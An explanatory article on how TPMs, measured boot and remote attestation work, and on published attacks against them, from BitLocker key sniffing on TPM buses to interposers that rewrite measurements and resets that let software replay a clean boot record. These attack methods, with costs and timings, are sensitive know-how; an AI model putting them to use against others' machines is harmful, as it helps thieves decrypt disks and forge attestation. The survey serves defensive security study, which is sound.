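# Attacks on TPMs and what they show about remote attestation of AI accelerators

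## How measured boot and remote attestation work

In remote attestation, a computer gives a distant party signed evidence of the software it started with. The question is whether a chip's signed report can prove to an outsider which firmware, the low-level code that runs before the operating system, a machine is running. Asking the machine for its firmware version is not enough, because an infected machine can return the version number of a healthy one.

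On most personal computers, the evidence comes from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a component that holds cryptographic keys, records what the computer booted and signs statements about that record. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium founded in 1999 to develop the TPM, publishes the standard. Windows 11 requires a TPM that follows version 2.0 of the standard, which the consortium still revises. Its *TPM 2.0 Library* page lists a March 2026 edition as the latest. AI accelerators, the data-centre chips that train and run AI models, now sign comparable reports about their own firmware.

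### The TPM and its two main forms

A TPM contains a random number generator, engines for hashing, encryption and signing, and a small permanent memory. It also has a set of Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs), typically 24, which hold the boot record. Software on the main processor can use the TPM to sign or decrypt data without having access to the private key, so even an attacker who fully controls the operating system should not be able to copy that key.

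The TPM acts only on commands from the processor and cannot read the processor's memory, so its record of the boot contains only what the processor sent.

A discrete TPM is a separate chip on the motherboard, connected to the processor by a simple standard bus. A firmware TPM is a program that accepts the same commands but runs on a protected processor inside the main chip or chipset. Intel's runs on a small embedded processor called the Management Engine, and AMD's runs on the AMD Secure Processor. Cloud providers also offer virtual TPMs, which are software that serves a virtual machine and depends on the security of the host.

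Specialists disagree about which form of TPM is safer. The Trusted Computing Group's *Overview of TCG Technologies for Device Identification and Attestation* (2024) notes that an integrated TPM may reduce the risk of someone tapping the bus, while a discrete TPM, which is a separate chip, can be manufactured to resist physical probing. Jacob, Werling and colleagues (2023) report in *faulTPM* that discrete TPMs are generally considered the most secure because of this tamper resistance. Werling, Zahin and Seifert (2025) argue in *Not Discrete Enough* that they are less secure, because a chip outside the processor always leaves a connection that an attacker can reach. Which form is safer depends on whether one expects attackers to target the chip or the wires around it.

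### Measured boot

A computer starts in stages. The first code to run initialises the hardware and starts the main firmware, which starts a boot loader, which starts the operating system kernel. In a measured boot, each stage computes a cryptographic hash of the next one and sends the hash to the TPM before handing over control. A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of its input. The same input always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different input with the same hash as a given one. The hash should cover everything in the next stage that affects security, including code, configuration and keys.

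Software cannot write a value of its choice into a PCR. It can only extend the register, which means that the TPM joins the old value to the new measurement and hashes the two together:

`PCR_new = H(PCR_old || m)`

Here H is the hash function, usually SHA-256, m is the new measurement, and || joins two strings end to end. The boot registers relevant here start at zero when the TPM resets. After three components with measurements m1, m2 and m3, the register holds H(H(H(0 || m1) || m2) || m3).

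As a simplified example, suppose that a PCR holds two digits, and that the "hash" writes the old value and the new measurement side by side as a four-digit number, divides it by 97 and keeps the remainder. The firmware's measurement is 41, the boot loader's is 27 and the kernel's is 58. An attacker then replaces the boot loader with an altered one whose measurement is 63.

| Component recorded | Clean boot | Boot with altered loader |
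|---|---|---|
| (start) | 00 | 00 |
| Firmware | 0041 gives 41 | 0041 gives 41 |
| Boot loader | 4127 gives 53 | 4163 gives 89 |
| Kernel | 5358 gives 23 | 8958 gives 34 |

The kernel is identical in both columns, but the final values differ because each new value is calculated partly from the previous result. The order also affects the result, so recording the boot loader before the firmware would give 25 after two steps instead of 53.

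Anyone can work the toy rule backwards. With the register at 89, a false kernel measurement of 47 makes 8947 and brings the register back to the clean value of 23. Nobody knows how to compute such a correction for a real hash function such as SHA-256. Once the altered boot loader runs, it controls the machine and can send the TPM any measurements it likes, including a false one for the kernel, but it cannot cancel the entry that the firmware made about the loader before the loader started.

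A PCR value combines many measurements into one number, and it is hard to tell from that number alone what was measured. The boot software therefore also keeps an event log, an unencrypted list of every measurement, the register that received it, and often a description such as the boot loader's name and version. Different boot stages use different registers, so updating one layer doesn't change the values for the others. On a PC, registers 0 to 7 cover the boot process up to the operating system, and Linux can then record measurements of individual files in register 10.

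Measured boot does not block any code from running, so a computer with malicious firmware starts as usual, but anyone who checks its registers can detect the difference. With Secure Boot, a separate mechanism on most PCs, the firmware runs a boot loader only if the loader carries an approved signature. Many machines use both.

### From a register to a remote proof

The verifier, the remote party that wants the evidence, first sends a challenge, which is a fresh random number. Software on the machine passes the challenge to the TPM and requests a quote, a statement of selected PCR values and the challenge, signed with a key called the attestation key. The machine then returns the quote, the event log and the certificates for the attestation key. Without the challenge, an owner could save one quote after a clean boot and keep presenting it while running other software.

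Every genuine quote begins with a fixed marker, and the TPM will not use the attestation key to sign data from outside the TPM that begins with that marker. Otherwise, malicious software could write a false quote and submit it to the TPM to be signed as ordinary data.

The verifier first follows the certificates to confirm that the attestation key belongs to a genuine TPM. It then checks the signature and checks that the challenge inside the quote is the one it just sent. Next, it replays the event log, starting from zero and applying the extend formula to each entry, and confirms that the result equals the quoted PCR values. Finally, it compares the entries with the expected values, which the software's maker normally publishes in a signed list.

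The verifier needs both of the last two checks, as the toy numbers illustrate. If the machine sends a log of 41, 27, 58 with a quote of 34, replaying the log gives 23, so the verifier knows that the log is false. If the machine sends 41, 63, 58 with the same quote, the log is accurate, but the verifier rejects the machine because 63 is not on its list. The first three checks establish that the log is the true record of the current boot, and only the fourth tests whether the software is acceptable.

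The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) points out that, beyond the cryptography, the verifier must be able to grant or withhold some privilege, because attestations do nothing for security if they are only stored in a log nobody reads.

Anyone can generate a key on a laptop and use it to sign the PCR values a verifier expects, so the verifier relies on a chain of certificates, starting with the TPM's maker, to recognize a real attestation key. During manufacture, the maker gives each TPM an endorsement key, or a secret seed from which the TPM can regenerate that key, and issues a certificate for the public half. The verifier can trace this certificate back to the maker's root certificate, which it already holds.

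The endorsement key identifies one TPM for life, and a machine that signed every report with it would let unrelated recipients pool their records and track the owner. By default, therefore, it can decrypt but cannot sign quotes. The owner has the TPM create a separate attestation key and must then show that the two keys sit in the same TPM, which takes a short protocol:

1. The owner sends a certificate authority the public half of the attestation key and the certificate of the endorsement key.
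2. The authority checks that certificate against the maker's root, picks a random secret and encrypts it to the endorsement key, in a form that also names the attestation key.
3. The TPM decrypts the secret, and releases it only if it holds the attestation key named in the message.
4. The owner returns the secret, and the authority issues a certificate for the attestation key.

The authority infers from the returned secret that one TPM holds both keys, without ever seeing a signature by the endorsement key. Some network equipment makers skip this protocol by certifying an attestation key in the factory. In either case, the attestation key is only as trustworthy as the first link in its chain of trust. The Trusted Computing Group's *EK-Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware Version* (2025) states that its protocols depend on a trusted endorsement key.

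The chain also does not establish which computer contains the TPM. A verifier that doesn't check this would accept a quote from a genuine TPM in a clean machine even if the software of interest ran on a different machine. The verifier can prevent this by checking a platform certificate, in which the computer's maker identifies the TPM it installed.

### Sealing, PINs and BitLocker

A TPM can also use its PCRs without a verifier, to seal a secret. Sealing encrypts the secret so that the TPM releases it only under set conditions, which may be particular PCR values, a password, or both. Because the TPM has little memory, the secret is usually stored on the computer's disk, encrypted under a storage key that only the TPM can use.

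The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Attestation Framework Part 1* (2025) calls this pattern implicit attestation, in which a device's use of the secret implies that it was the right device in the right state. Experiments on stolen laptops are relevant to signed firmware reports because a sealed disk key and a quote depend on the same registers. An attacker who can put false values into those registers defeats both.

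People choose short passwords, so the TPM limits the number and rate of wrong guesses, a protection called PIN lockout. According to Jacob and colleagues, Windows allows one attempt every ten minutes after 32 failures. At that rate, a thief would need about 19 years to try all one million six-digit PINs and about ten weeks to try all the four-digit ones. If the thief could test guesses against a copy of the encrypted data without the TPM, only the speed of their computers would limit the search.

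BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows, uses all of these parts, and researchers often choose it to demonstrate attacks on TPMs. It encrypts the data with a disk key, which Microsoft calls the Full Volume Encryption Key, and encrypts the disk key with a second key, the volume master key. BitLocker stores an encrypted copy of the volume master key for each way of unlocking the disk. By default there are two copies. The TPM seals one, and a long numeric recovery key, which the user prints out or keeps elsewhere, encrypts the other.

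The layers let a user change a PIN or add a new way of unlocking the disk without re-encrypting every file. They also make the volume master key a natural target. The encrypted disk key is stored in an unencrypted part of the volume, so anyone who has the disk and the volume master key can decrypt the whole volume on another computer.

In BitLocker's TPM-only mode, matching PCR values are the only condition for releasing the volume master key. At each start, the Windows boot code requests the key, and the TPM unseals it if the current PCR values match those fixed at setup. The user notices nothing before the ordinary login screen. If malicious firmware has changed the measurements, the TPM withholds the key and BitLocker prompts for the recovery key. This protects a disk that someone has removed from its computer. It gives less protection when a thief takes the entire laptop, because the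 TPM is still attached and will unseal the key at every normal start. The thief must then get past the login screen, intercept the key, or make the TPM release it when it should not.

In the TPM-plus-PIN setting, the user must also type a PIN before Windows loads, and the PIN lockout limits guessing. The PIN and the boot check each give some protection if the other fails. For example, a thief who has watched the owner type the PIN still needs the approved boot software, which leads to a login screen.

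Published accounts differ on which registers BitLocker checks. Jacob and colleagues list PCRs 0, 2, 4 and 11, whereas Werling and colleagues list 7 and 11 and describe them as the Windows 11 default. The set depends on the configuration. PCR 4 holds a hash of the boot loader's code, so it changes with every update to that code. PCR 7 records the state of Secure Boot, including the certificate that approved the boot loader, so it stays the same if the new version is approved under the same certificate. Checking PCR 7 instead of PCR 4 therefore spares users a recovery prompt after each update, but it doesn't distinguish a current boot loader from an outdated one approved under the same certificate.

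Windows uses PCR 11 differently, to prevent the volume master key from being released twice in the same session. The register still holds zero when Windows unseals the key, and Windows extends it immediately afterwards. The TPM will not release the key to any program that runs later in the session, because the register then holds the wrong value.

### What a verifier has to assume

A verifier that accepts a quote relies on five assumptions that it cannot check from the quote, and researchers have broken each of them on at least one device.

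The private halves of the attestation key and the endorsement key must never leave the TPM. Someone who copies an attestation key can sign any PCR values and any challenge on any computer, and the forged quote will pass the same mathematical checks as a real one. Stealing an endorsement key does more lasting damage, because the thief can keep getting certificates for new attestation keys from a certificate authority.

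The PCRs must return to zero only when the whole computer restarts. The event log lists the measurements of a clean boot, so they are not secret. If an attacker can restart the TPM alone while other software keeps running, that software can send the TPM those measurements in order and reproduce the approved value. The TPM will then use its genuine key to sign a false record of the boot.

Measured boot depends on a correct first measurement. Each stage measures the next, so the chain must start with code that no earlier stage has measured. Engineers call this code a root of trust because the rest of the system relies on it to behave correctly and nothing else checks it. It runs on the main processor, outside any discrete TPM. If it sends the TPM the hash of good firmware while starting bad firmware, every later entry is worthless.

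This unchecked starting point can include more than the first code, because the Trusted Computing Group notes that a processor may have to load its microcode and set up its memory controller before it can measure anything. Makers can put the first code in read-only memory, where they can never repair a mistake in it, or they can allow updates that carry their signature, which requires the update mechanism to be sound too.

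The TPM is itself a root of trust for storing and signing the record. The Trusted Computing Group's *New TPM specification redefines firmware security for connected devices* (2025) announced a revision of the standard that lets users check cryptographically which firmware the TPM is running. Before the revision, they could only assume that the TPM worked.

The attestation key's certificate must belong to a real TPM. This requires the manufacturer to certify only endorsement keys stored inside its TPMs, the certificate authority to run its protocol correctly, and the code on both sides to have no flaws that would allow a certificate for a key outside a TPM. If a key held in ordinary software gets a valid certificate, its owner can forge quotes without using a TPM.

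*Safe expected values.* A matching hash shows that the machine started particular firmware, but the verifier needs an independent reason to think that firmware is safe. The Trusted Computing Group says a software hash "only becomes meaningful once tied to something real like an audit". Old releases are an ongoing problem because a version with a known security hole still has a valid hash and the maker's valid signature, so it will keep passing until someone removes it from the list of expected values.

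The PCRs record what the machine loaded at start-up. An attacker who exploits a vulnerability in approved firmware after boot can do so without changing any PCR, and the next quote will then be fresh, correctly signed and still show the approved values.

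## Reading BitLocker keys from the wires of a discrete TPM

When a thief switches on a stolen laptop that uses BitLocker in TPM-only mode, the TPM unseals the volume master key. If the TPM is discrete, the key then travels unencrypted to the processor along a few metal tracks on the motherboard. A thief who records the signals on those tracks during start-up can decrypt the disk.

The weakness is the bus rather than the TPM, which compared the registers correctly, released the key under the conditions that Windows set, and kept its own private keys inside the chip. The common buses are LPC (Low Pin Count) on older PCs, SPI (Serial Peripheral Interface) on most current ones, and I2C, mainly on small embedded devices. All are slow enough to record with cheap equipment. The TPM standard requires chips on an SPI bus to support clock rates of 10 to 24 MHz. Nurmi (2020), of the security company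 F-Secure (now WithSecure), advises sampling at four times the clock rate or more, which instruments costing a few hundred euros can do.

TPM makers have put much of their effort into protecting the inside of the chip. *TPM Genie* (Boone, 2018) recalls that Christopher Tarnovsky extracted secrets from an Infineon security chip in 2010, but needed acid, a focused ion beam and conductive needles. Boone complains that the makers and the Trusted Computing Group prepared for such slow, expensive attacks and "entirely ignored the path of least resistance", the bus. Winter and Dietrich had already pointed to it. Their paper *A Hijacker's Guide to the LPC Bus* (2012) examined the bus then most common in PCs, and their follow-up, *A hijacker's guide to communication interfaces of the trusted platform module* (2013), describes the TPM's communication channel as insecure compared with the chip.

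### From a laboratory exercise to 43 seconds

Denis Andzakovic published a full account of the attack on BitLocker in Pulse Security's *Extracting BitLocker keys from a TPM* (2019). He first attacked an HP laptop with a TPM that followed the older 1.2 standard. He recorded the laptop's LPC bus with a logic analyser, an instrument that captures digital signals on several wires at once. The analyser's memory could not hold a whole start-up, so he spliced separate recordings together. He then attacked a Microsoft Surface Pro 3 using a small board with an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can configure, which he set to keep only the TPM's data. The Surface had a TPM 2.0, and that standard supports encrypting this traffic, but Windows did not turn the encryption on, so the same attack worked.

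Andzakovic broke the Surface's screen while opening the case. The damage would matter to an attacker who wanted to return the device unnoticed, but not to a thief. Copying the 128 GB drive took about eight more minutes.

The following year, Nurmi carried out the attack on the SPI bus of a Dell Latitude E5470 running Windows 10. The laptop's TPM has no legs to attach probes to, but he could attach ordinary clips to a larger chip on the same bus, so he needed no soldering. He also published software that searches the recorded traffic for the key, which it can recognise because BitLocker stores it in a publicly documented format.

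Microsoft's documentation associates attacks of this kind with skill and lengthy physical access. *Beating Bitlocker In 43 Seconds* (Fabio, 2024) reports on a hardware researcher known as stacksmashing, who tested how long that access needs to be. He designed a carrier board for a Raspberry Pi Pico, a hobbyist's microcontroller, with spring-loaded contacts that he pressed against the motherboard of an early Lenovo X1 Carbon. The attack took 43 seconds, not counting the time he spent designing the board for that model, and a thief would still have to copy the drive or take it away.

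The X1 Carbon in that demonstration was about ten years old, but within days Tom's Hardware's *BitLocker key sniffing is still possible on modern Windows 11 laptops* reported that Stu Kennedy had recovered the key from a 2023 X1 Carbon Gen 11 running Windows 11. Two security firms repeated the attack on business laptops in the same year as the demonstration. NVISO returned to the Latitude E5470, now with Windows 11, because its TPM works in the same way as those in current Dell and HP business models. Compass Security's *Microsoft BitLocker Bypasses are Practical* describes how two employees carried out the attack on a ThinkPad T470 after a two-day course.

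| Source | Computer | Bus | Main equipment | Time reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse Security, 2019 | HP laptop, TPM 1.2 | LPC | Logic analyser | Not stated |
| Pulse Security, 2019 | Surface Pro 3, TPM 2.0 | LPC | FPGA board, about NZ$40 | Not stated |
| Nurmi, 2020 | Dell Latitude E5470, Windows 10 | SPI | Logic analyser | Under a minute to record the key |
| Fabio, 2024 | Lenovo X1 Carbon, 1st or 2nd generation | LPC | Raspberry Pi Pico, under $10 | 43 seconds |
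| Tom's Hardware, 2024 | Lenovo X1 Carbon Gen 11, Windows 11 | SPI | Not stated | Not stated |
| Compass Security, 2024 | Lenovo ThinkPad T470 | SPI | Under CHF 1,000 in all | Not stated |
| NVISO, 2024 | Dell Latitude E5470, Windows 11 | SPI | Logic analyser, about €300 | A few hours at most |

How far this generalises is disputed. Responding to the research in February 2024, Dell argued that an attacker must work out a new technique for each maker and model, and that designs change too often for the attack to scale. *TPM Sniffing Attacks Against Non-Bitlocker Targets* (Wetzels, 2022), written for people who carry out authorised break-ins, confirms part of this. The useful contacts may be under a fan or on the far side of the board, and a different revision of the same motherboard may use a different bus. Wetzels advises practising on the exact model first.

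But somebody has to do that work only once per laptop model. By early 2024, Kennedy's web page had instructions for seven modern laptops. The preparation is worthwhile when a company issues one model to all its staff. In *A Decade of BitLocker Vulnerabilities*, a survey for the forensic software maker Elcomsoft, Afonin (2026) estimates that the attack affects most business laptops sold between roughly 2016 and 2023. The equipment is also cheap. Wavestone's *BitLocker Overview* (2026) prices the probes and analyser at €140, and HP (2026), which sells a countermeasure, puts the hardware at $20.

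### PINs, encrypted sessions and integrated TPMs

The simplest defence is BitLocker's TPM-plus-PIN setting. A thief without the PIN records nothing useful, however often they restart the laptop. When Andzakovic reported his results, Microsoft replied that the behaviour was known and applied to all discrete TPMs, and that since 2008 it had told customers concerned about such attacks to require something more than the TPM at start-up.

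Microsoft's *BitLocker countermeasures*, in the version online in April 2024, keeps to that position. TPM-only mode is the default, and Microsoft considers it sufficient against an unskilled attacker or one with limited physical access. Against a skilled attacker with plenty of time, it recommends a PIN, preferably one that includes letters, and shutting down or hibernating the computer instead of leaving it asleep. Microsoft acknowledges that on some systems an attacker can get past TPM-only mode "for a reasonable cost". Dell gives the same advice about PINs. Windows Central reported that Microsoft again recommended moving from TPM-only mode to a PIN in 2026, this time because of an unrelated flaw called YellowKey.

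Few organisations seem to have followed the advice. Compass Security found TPM-only mode at virtually all its customers. PINs are inconvenient because people forget them and because a remote administrator cannot restart a machine that waits for someone to type one.

A PIN also leaves the bus traffic unencrypted. Nurmi points out that an attacker who records it while the owner types the PIN still gets the key. Wetzels suggests that a small device hidden on the motherboard could store the key until the attacker comes back for it. In some companies the PIN is barely secret. Compass Security has seen one simple PIN shared across thousands of machines and never changed.

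TPM 2.0 already has a feature, called parameter encryption, that would protect the key from eavesdroppers. As NVISO describes it, the processor sends the TPM a random value encrypted with one of the TPM's public keys. Both sides derive the same temporary session key from that value, and the TPM uses the session key to encrypt the sensitive part of its reply. Someone recording the bus cannot work out the session key without the TPM's private key, so they cannot read the volume master key.

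Windows does not use this feature for BitLocker. Andzakovic found it missing in 2019, Nurmi in 2020 and NVISO in November 2024, and in May 2026 Afonin still described the key as crossing the bus in cleartext. Microsoft's April 2024 page does not list it among the countermeasures. Wetzels compared BitLocker with five Linux tools in 2022 and found that none of them encrypted the traffic and only one, safeboot, required a PIN by default. By 2024, Dell could cite Ubuntu's disk encryption as encrypting the traffic, and it argued that Windows could solve the problem in software too.

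Parameter encryption fails if the processor encrypts its random value to the wrong public key. A device that an attacker inserts into the bus can supply its own public key, decrypt the value and read everything that follows. To detect the switch, the processor needs a trustworthy copy of the TPM's public key before communication starts, but it usually has no protected place to keep one. Wetzels calls this a chicken-and-egg problem. The endorsement key's certificate helps only if the start-up software checks it.

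In March 2026, HP announced TPM Guard, a hardware defense that encrypts the link and cryptographically binds the TPM to one computer, so the chip stops working if removed. HP has offered the design to the Trusted Computing Group as a standard. According to ITPro's *It’s not a good look for the PC ecosystem as a whole*, HP planned to deliver TPM Guard to customers as a firmware update in July 2026 and expected an industry standard to take a couple of years.

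Some makers also try to detect when the case is opened. On recent Dell business computers, administrators can set the PCRs to change when this happens, which makes the TPM withhold the disk key. The PCRs then reflect physical tampering as well as software, but only if the sensor detects it. Compass Security warns that a careful attacker can drill through the case and leave the cover in place, so it does not regard such switches as a primary defence.

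The remaining option is to use a TPM with no exposed bus, such as a firmware TPM, which Jacob and colleagues describe as immune to this attack for that reason. Dell still fits discrete TPMs in its business machines because it says firmware TPMs bring other security trade-offs. Jacob and colleagues also provide evidence for that view, as they extracted the secrets of AMD's firmware TPM by disturbing its voltage.

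### Why a recording does not forge a quote

All these demonstrations recovered a secret that the TPM had released. A quote contains no secret, and the key that signs it never crosses the bus. An eavesdropper on the bus learns only the challenge, the PCR values and the signature, which the verifier also sees, and cannot reuse the quote to answer a later challenge.

Reading the bus therefore leaves ordinary remote attestation intact but defeats implicit attestation. If the TPM sends the sealed secret to the processor unencrypted, anyone who records it can use it on another computer running any software.

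Wetzels describes an intermediate case in Windows 10 IoT Core, a version of Windows for small connected devices. Microsoft's cloud service and the device's TPM share an access key, which the TPM uses to sign tokens that the device presents when it requests access. An eavesdropper present when the owner sets up the device can record the key, but one who arrives later can record only tokens. The difference is large for a verifier, because an attacker with the key can produce new proofs instead of just repeating old ones.

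A thief who has the volume master key can also write to the disk, and both Nurmi and NVISO note that this is enough to take control of Windows. If the thief alters a program that no boot stage measures, the PCRs and the next quote stay the same, and the quote is still accurate about the software it covers.

### Altering measurements on the way to the TPM

An attacker who can change the traffic as well as read it can make a genuine TPM sign a false record. In 2018 Jeremy Boone of the security firm NCC Group built a device, called TPM Genie, to do this. It is an interposer that sits on the bus between the processor and the TPM, passes most messages through and rewrites selected ones. Boone put its cost at under $50 in the title of a talk.

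In Boone's example, an attacker modifies a computer's firmware so that the operating system starts a remote-login service. Measured boot correctly produces a new hash for the modified code, but the interposer replaces it with the original code's hash in the message to the TPM. The TPM extends its register with that hash, so the register records a clean boot.

The toy registers used earlier to explain measured boot show the effect. The firmware measures the altered boot loader and sends 63. The interposer delivers 27 instead, so the register moves from 41 to 53, and after the kernel's measurement it reaches the clean value of 23. The firmware has also written 63 into the event log, and replaying that log would reveal the attack. But the altered software now controls the machine, so it can send the verifier a log of 41, 27, 58 instead. The replay and the quote then both give 23, the challenge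 is fresh and the signature is genuine, so every check the verifier can make succeeds.

The attacker does not steal a key or forge a certificate, and the root of trust measures the next stage correctly. A verifier that relies on a correct measurement must therefore also assume that the measurement reached the TPM unchanged. With a discrete TPM, whether that is true depends on who has had access to the motherboard.

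The standard defends against tampering by letting the processor and the TPM add an authentication code to each message. The code is calculated with a shared secret and no longer matches if anyone changes the message. Boone found two gaps in this defence. The first is that the standard makes the codes optional for many commands, including the one that extends a PCR, and every implementation that NCC Group surveyed left them out wherever they were optional. The second, which weakens parameter encryption, is in how the two sides set up their shared secret. They use the TPM's public endorsement key, but an interposer can substitute its own key unless the driver first checks the certificate, and Boone could not find any driver that did.

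NCC Group also found more than 30 memory errors in the code that the Linux kernel and several boot programs use to read the TPM's replies. Boone showed that an interposer could crash Linux by falsifying the stated length of a reply. He warned that an attacker might use such errors to take over a machine after it had booted cleanly, though he demonstrated only the crash. In such a takeover, the interposer would not need to alter the PCRs, because they would already be correct.

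TPM Genie worked only on the I2C bus, which Boone chose because it made the device easier to build. PCs at the time usually used LPC. He thought his hardware might be too slow for LPC or SPI, and that a later version might need an FPGA. The experiment established the principle on a real TPM but did not show the attack on a typical PC or server. However, the principle does not depend on the type of bus.

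The attacker also needs physical access. Many servers have the TPM on a plug-in card, and Boone estimated that a practised attacker could insert an interposer there in seconds. His likely scenarios included a rogue data-centre employee and interception during delivery. He advised manufacturers to solder the TPM to the circuit board, cover it in resin and bury the tracks inside the board, but thought putting the TPM inside the processor's package would be even better.

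Linux developers disagreed that year about whether the TPM was designed to withstand this kind of attack. Gunthorpe (2018), in *Documenting the proposal for TPM 2.0 security*, argued that it was not. In his view, the hardware guarantees only that nobody can steal the private keys, and the PCRs protect against malicious software but not against someone with tools and access to the board. James Bottomley, another kernel developer, replied that a TPM is supposed to attest to the state of a device under someone else's control, such as a company laptop in an employee's hands. If Gunthorpe is right about the design, a quote from a discrete TPM is weak evidence when the person holding the machine is under suspicion.

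Bottomley believed that he could stop an interposer from producing approved PCR values, though not from spoiling them. Spoiling is tolerable because it leads a verifier to reject an honest machine, never to accept a dishonest one. *Recent TPM Security enhancements to the Linux Kernel* (2024) describes his later work on protections in the kernel. According to the programme of SCALE (2026), a Linux conference, his newer tools can validate the TPM at every boot and check for a substituted one while the system runs. But Gunthorpe's objection concerned an interposer that acts before the kernel starts, by blocking the message in which the firmware records the boot loader.

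## Resetting a discrete TPM and replaying a clean boot record

An interposer has to be on the bus while the computer starts, so that it can alter measurements on their way to the TPM. An attacker can produce the same false record more easily by letting the TPM record the altered software correctly, then resetting only the TPM while that software keeps running. The PCRs return to zero, and the software fills them again with the measurements of a clean boot.

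In the earlier toy example, the altered boot loader left the register at 34 instead of the clean value of 23. A reset returns the register to 00. The software then sends 41, 27 and 58 in order, and the register reaches 23.

Replay works because measurements are deterministic and carry no secret or signature to identify the sender. A TPM that has just restarted accepts them from the operating system just as it does from the firmware, and the operating system can copy them from the event log.

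*OSLO* (Kauer, 2007) states that a chain of hashes is trustworthy only if nobody can replace the first code to run, no code runs unmeasured, and nobody can reset the PCRs without handing control to trusted code.

### Kauer's discovery

In July 2004, Kauer found that a TPM built to version 1.1 of the standard had a reset bit, meant for maintenance, in one of its control registers. Software could set this bit to restart the chip without restarting the computer, and could then reproduce any PCR value. Kauer thought the practical damage was small, because no product used sealing or remote attestation with version 1.1 chips.

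Other TPMs had no such bit, so Kauer tried a physical attack. The LPC bus has a separate reset line, and he triggered it by hand on several TPMs mounted on plug-in boards. He first had to disconnect the line from the rest of the bus, because the keyboard controller was receiving the reset signal too. The reset returned the PCRs to their default values, a state normally available only to the firmware. He presumed the attack would work on any TPM.

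Kauer also obtained blank registers without resetting anything. An HP nx6325 laptop accepted firmware updates without checking a signature, so he changed a single bit in the firmware's TPM driver and stopped every measurement from reaching the TPM.

In *A Security Assessment of Trusted Platform Modules*, his undergraduate thesis at Dartmouth College, Sparks (2007) repeated the physical reset on an IBM desktop. He was already working on the attack when Kauer's account appeared. He also explained how it could be used against remote attestation. An attacker would record the measurements of a trusted boot, start the computer from a different disk, reset the TPM and send it the recorded measurements. Sparks did not run the full sequence. He showed that a reset TPM would accept new measurements, and relied on other researchers' work for the recording.

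### Resets without opening the case

The early physical attacks required someone to open the computer. *A Bad Dream* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to reset the TPM with software alone, by putting the computer to sleep.

When a PC sleeps, it cuts power to almost everything except its memory, so the TPM loses power too. The operating system is supposed to tell the TPM to save its state before the PC sleeps, and the firmware tells the TPM to restore that state when the PC wakes. The firmware does not repeat the boot measurements. In *UNTESTED*, a proposed change to the open-source firmware coreboot, Heymans quotes the Trusted Computing Group's rule that the saved state loads "without re-measuring Pre-OS components".

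If the operating system skipped the save, the TPM had nothing to restore. Under version 1.2 of the standard, the TPM entered a failure mode and stayed unusable until the computer restarted. Under version 2.0, it returned an error but still accepted a command to start again with empty registers. The standard called for the firmware to take "corrective action" but did not define it.

Han and colleagues assumed an intruder who has administrator control of a computer but cannot touch its circuit board or install modified firmware. The intruder wants to hide that control from a remote verifier. The researchers altered the Linux kernel so that it did not save the TPM's state before sleep. They then put the computer to sleep, woke it and replayed the event log, replacing the hashes of their altered boot loader and kernel with those of the original files.

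They tried this on eleven combinations of computer and TPM. All six with a TPM 2.0 allowed the reset, and on five of them the replay reproduced the clean values. On the sixth, a Gigabyte board, the replay gave the wrong values because the firmware had logged two measurements without sending them to the TPM. An attacker who noticed the mismatch could presumably leave those entries out. The attack failed on all five combinations with a TPM 1.2, where four TPMs entered failure mode and one kept its register values. A Dell Optiplex 7040 was vulnerable with a TPM 2.0 but not with a TPM 1.2, although it ran the same firmware in both tests.

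Two years later, *BitLeaker* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2020) used the sleep reset to make a TPM release BitLocker's volume master key. The flaw also affected Intel's firmware TPM, apparently because the computer's firmware used the same code for both kinds of TPM. Updates to that firmware largely fixed the problem. The paper lists ten computers and motherboards with firmware from 2019 and 2020, and only one, an ASUS board, was still vulnerable.

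*TPM GPIO fail* (2024) describes a way for software to reset the TPM without putting the computer to sleep. On Intel computers, the chipset has a pin that resets the devices on the TPM's bus. Hardware normally controls this pin, but like many chipset pins, it can serve more than one purpose, and software chooses which. An operating system can take over the pin and switch it off and on. The TPM then resets as it would in a real restart, while the operating system keeps running.

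The firmware can prevent this by locking the pin's settings before it starts any other software. Intel said that the flaw lay with computer makers, not its own products, because its confidential guide for firmware writers covers the lock. The researcher who reported the flaw had found no device on the market that set the lock correctly. Coreboot contained code to set the lock, but the code did not work on Intel chips older than Meteor Lake.

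Locking the pin does not help if the firmware itself is malicious. In one mode of Intel's Boot Guard, the hardware measures the firmware into the TPM and then runs it whatever the result. According to *TPM GPIO fail*, malicious firmware could then reset the TPM and replace that measurement with a good one, falsifying the entry that is supposed to identify the firmware.

Intel declined to address this variant, arguing that it requires physical access, which would also let the attacker attach an interposer to a discrete TPM. The researcher agreed, but gave the example of an owner who leaves a laptop unattended and later checks its measurements for signs of tampering. An interposer is difficult to install permanently in a computer the owner will get back, whereas rewriting the firmware's memory chip leaves no extra hardware behind.

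### The 2025 experiment on two Windows 11 machines

Makers can fix the sleep flaw and lock the chipset pin through firmware updates, but an update cannot easily prevent someone from resetting the TPM by hand. Twenty years after Kauer's discovery, the Open Source Firmware Conference's programme entry for *Practical PCR forgery* (2024) still described such attacks as less well known than attacks on the bus. Werling and colleagues then tested whether the physical reset still worked on recent hardware.

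The experiments used a Lenovo ThinkPad T480 laptop, which has its TPM on the motherboard, and a desktop with an ASRock B850 motherboard and a plug-in TPM. Both had the same model of Infineon TPM 2.0 and ran Windows 11 with BitLocker in TPM-only mode, bound to PCRs 7 and 11. The simulated attacker had brief access to the motherboard and could boot Linux from a USB stick.

Secure Boot allows Linux to start because Microsoft signs Linux boot loaders as well as its own. But it uses a different certificate for each, so PCR 7 holds the wrong value for BitLocker after Linux starts, and the TPM does not release the key.

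With Linux running, the researchers saved the event log and reset the TPM. On the desktop, they briefly disconnected the TPM module's power. On the laptop, the TPM faces the keyboard and is hard to reach, so they used circuit diagrams found online to locate a point on its reset line that they could reach by removing only the bottom cover. On both computers, Linux kept running and the PCRs returned to zero.

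The saved log was correct for PCR 7 up to the entry for the boot loader's certificate, so the researchers replayed it to that point. They then needed the entry that booting Windows would have produced. They downloaded the public Windows certificate from Microsoft, arranged the data as the firmware would have, and computed the hash. In their earlier attack, Han and colleagues had taken this entry from another Windows PC. The researchers left PCR 11 unchanged because the reset had already set it to zero.

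The registers now matched the conditions Windows had set, so the TPM released the volume master key. The researchers used it to open the Windows disk from Linux, where they could read and change every file. The attack took less than ten minutes on each computer, with most of that time spent on the hardware and on reconnecting Linux to the TPM.

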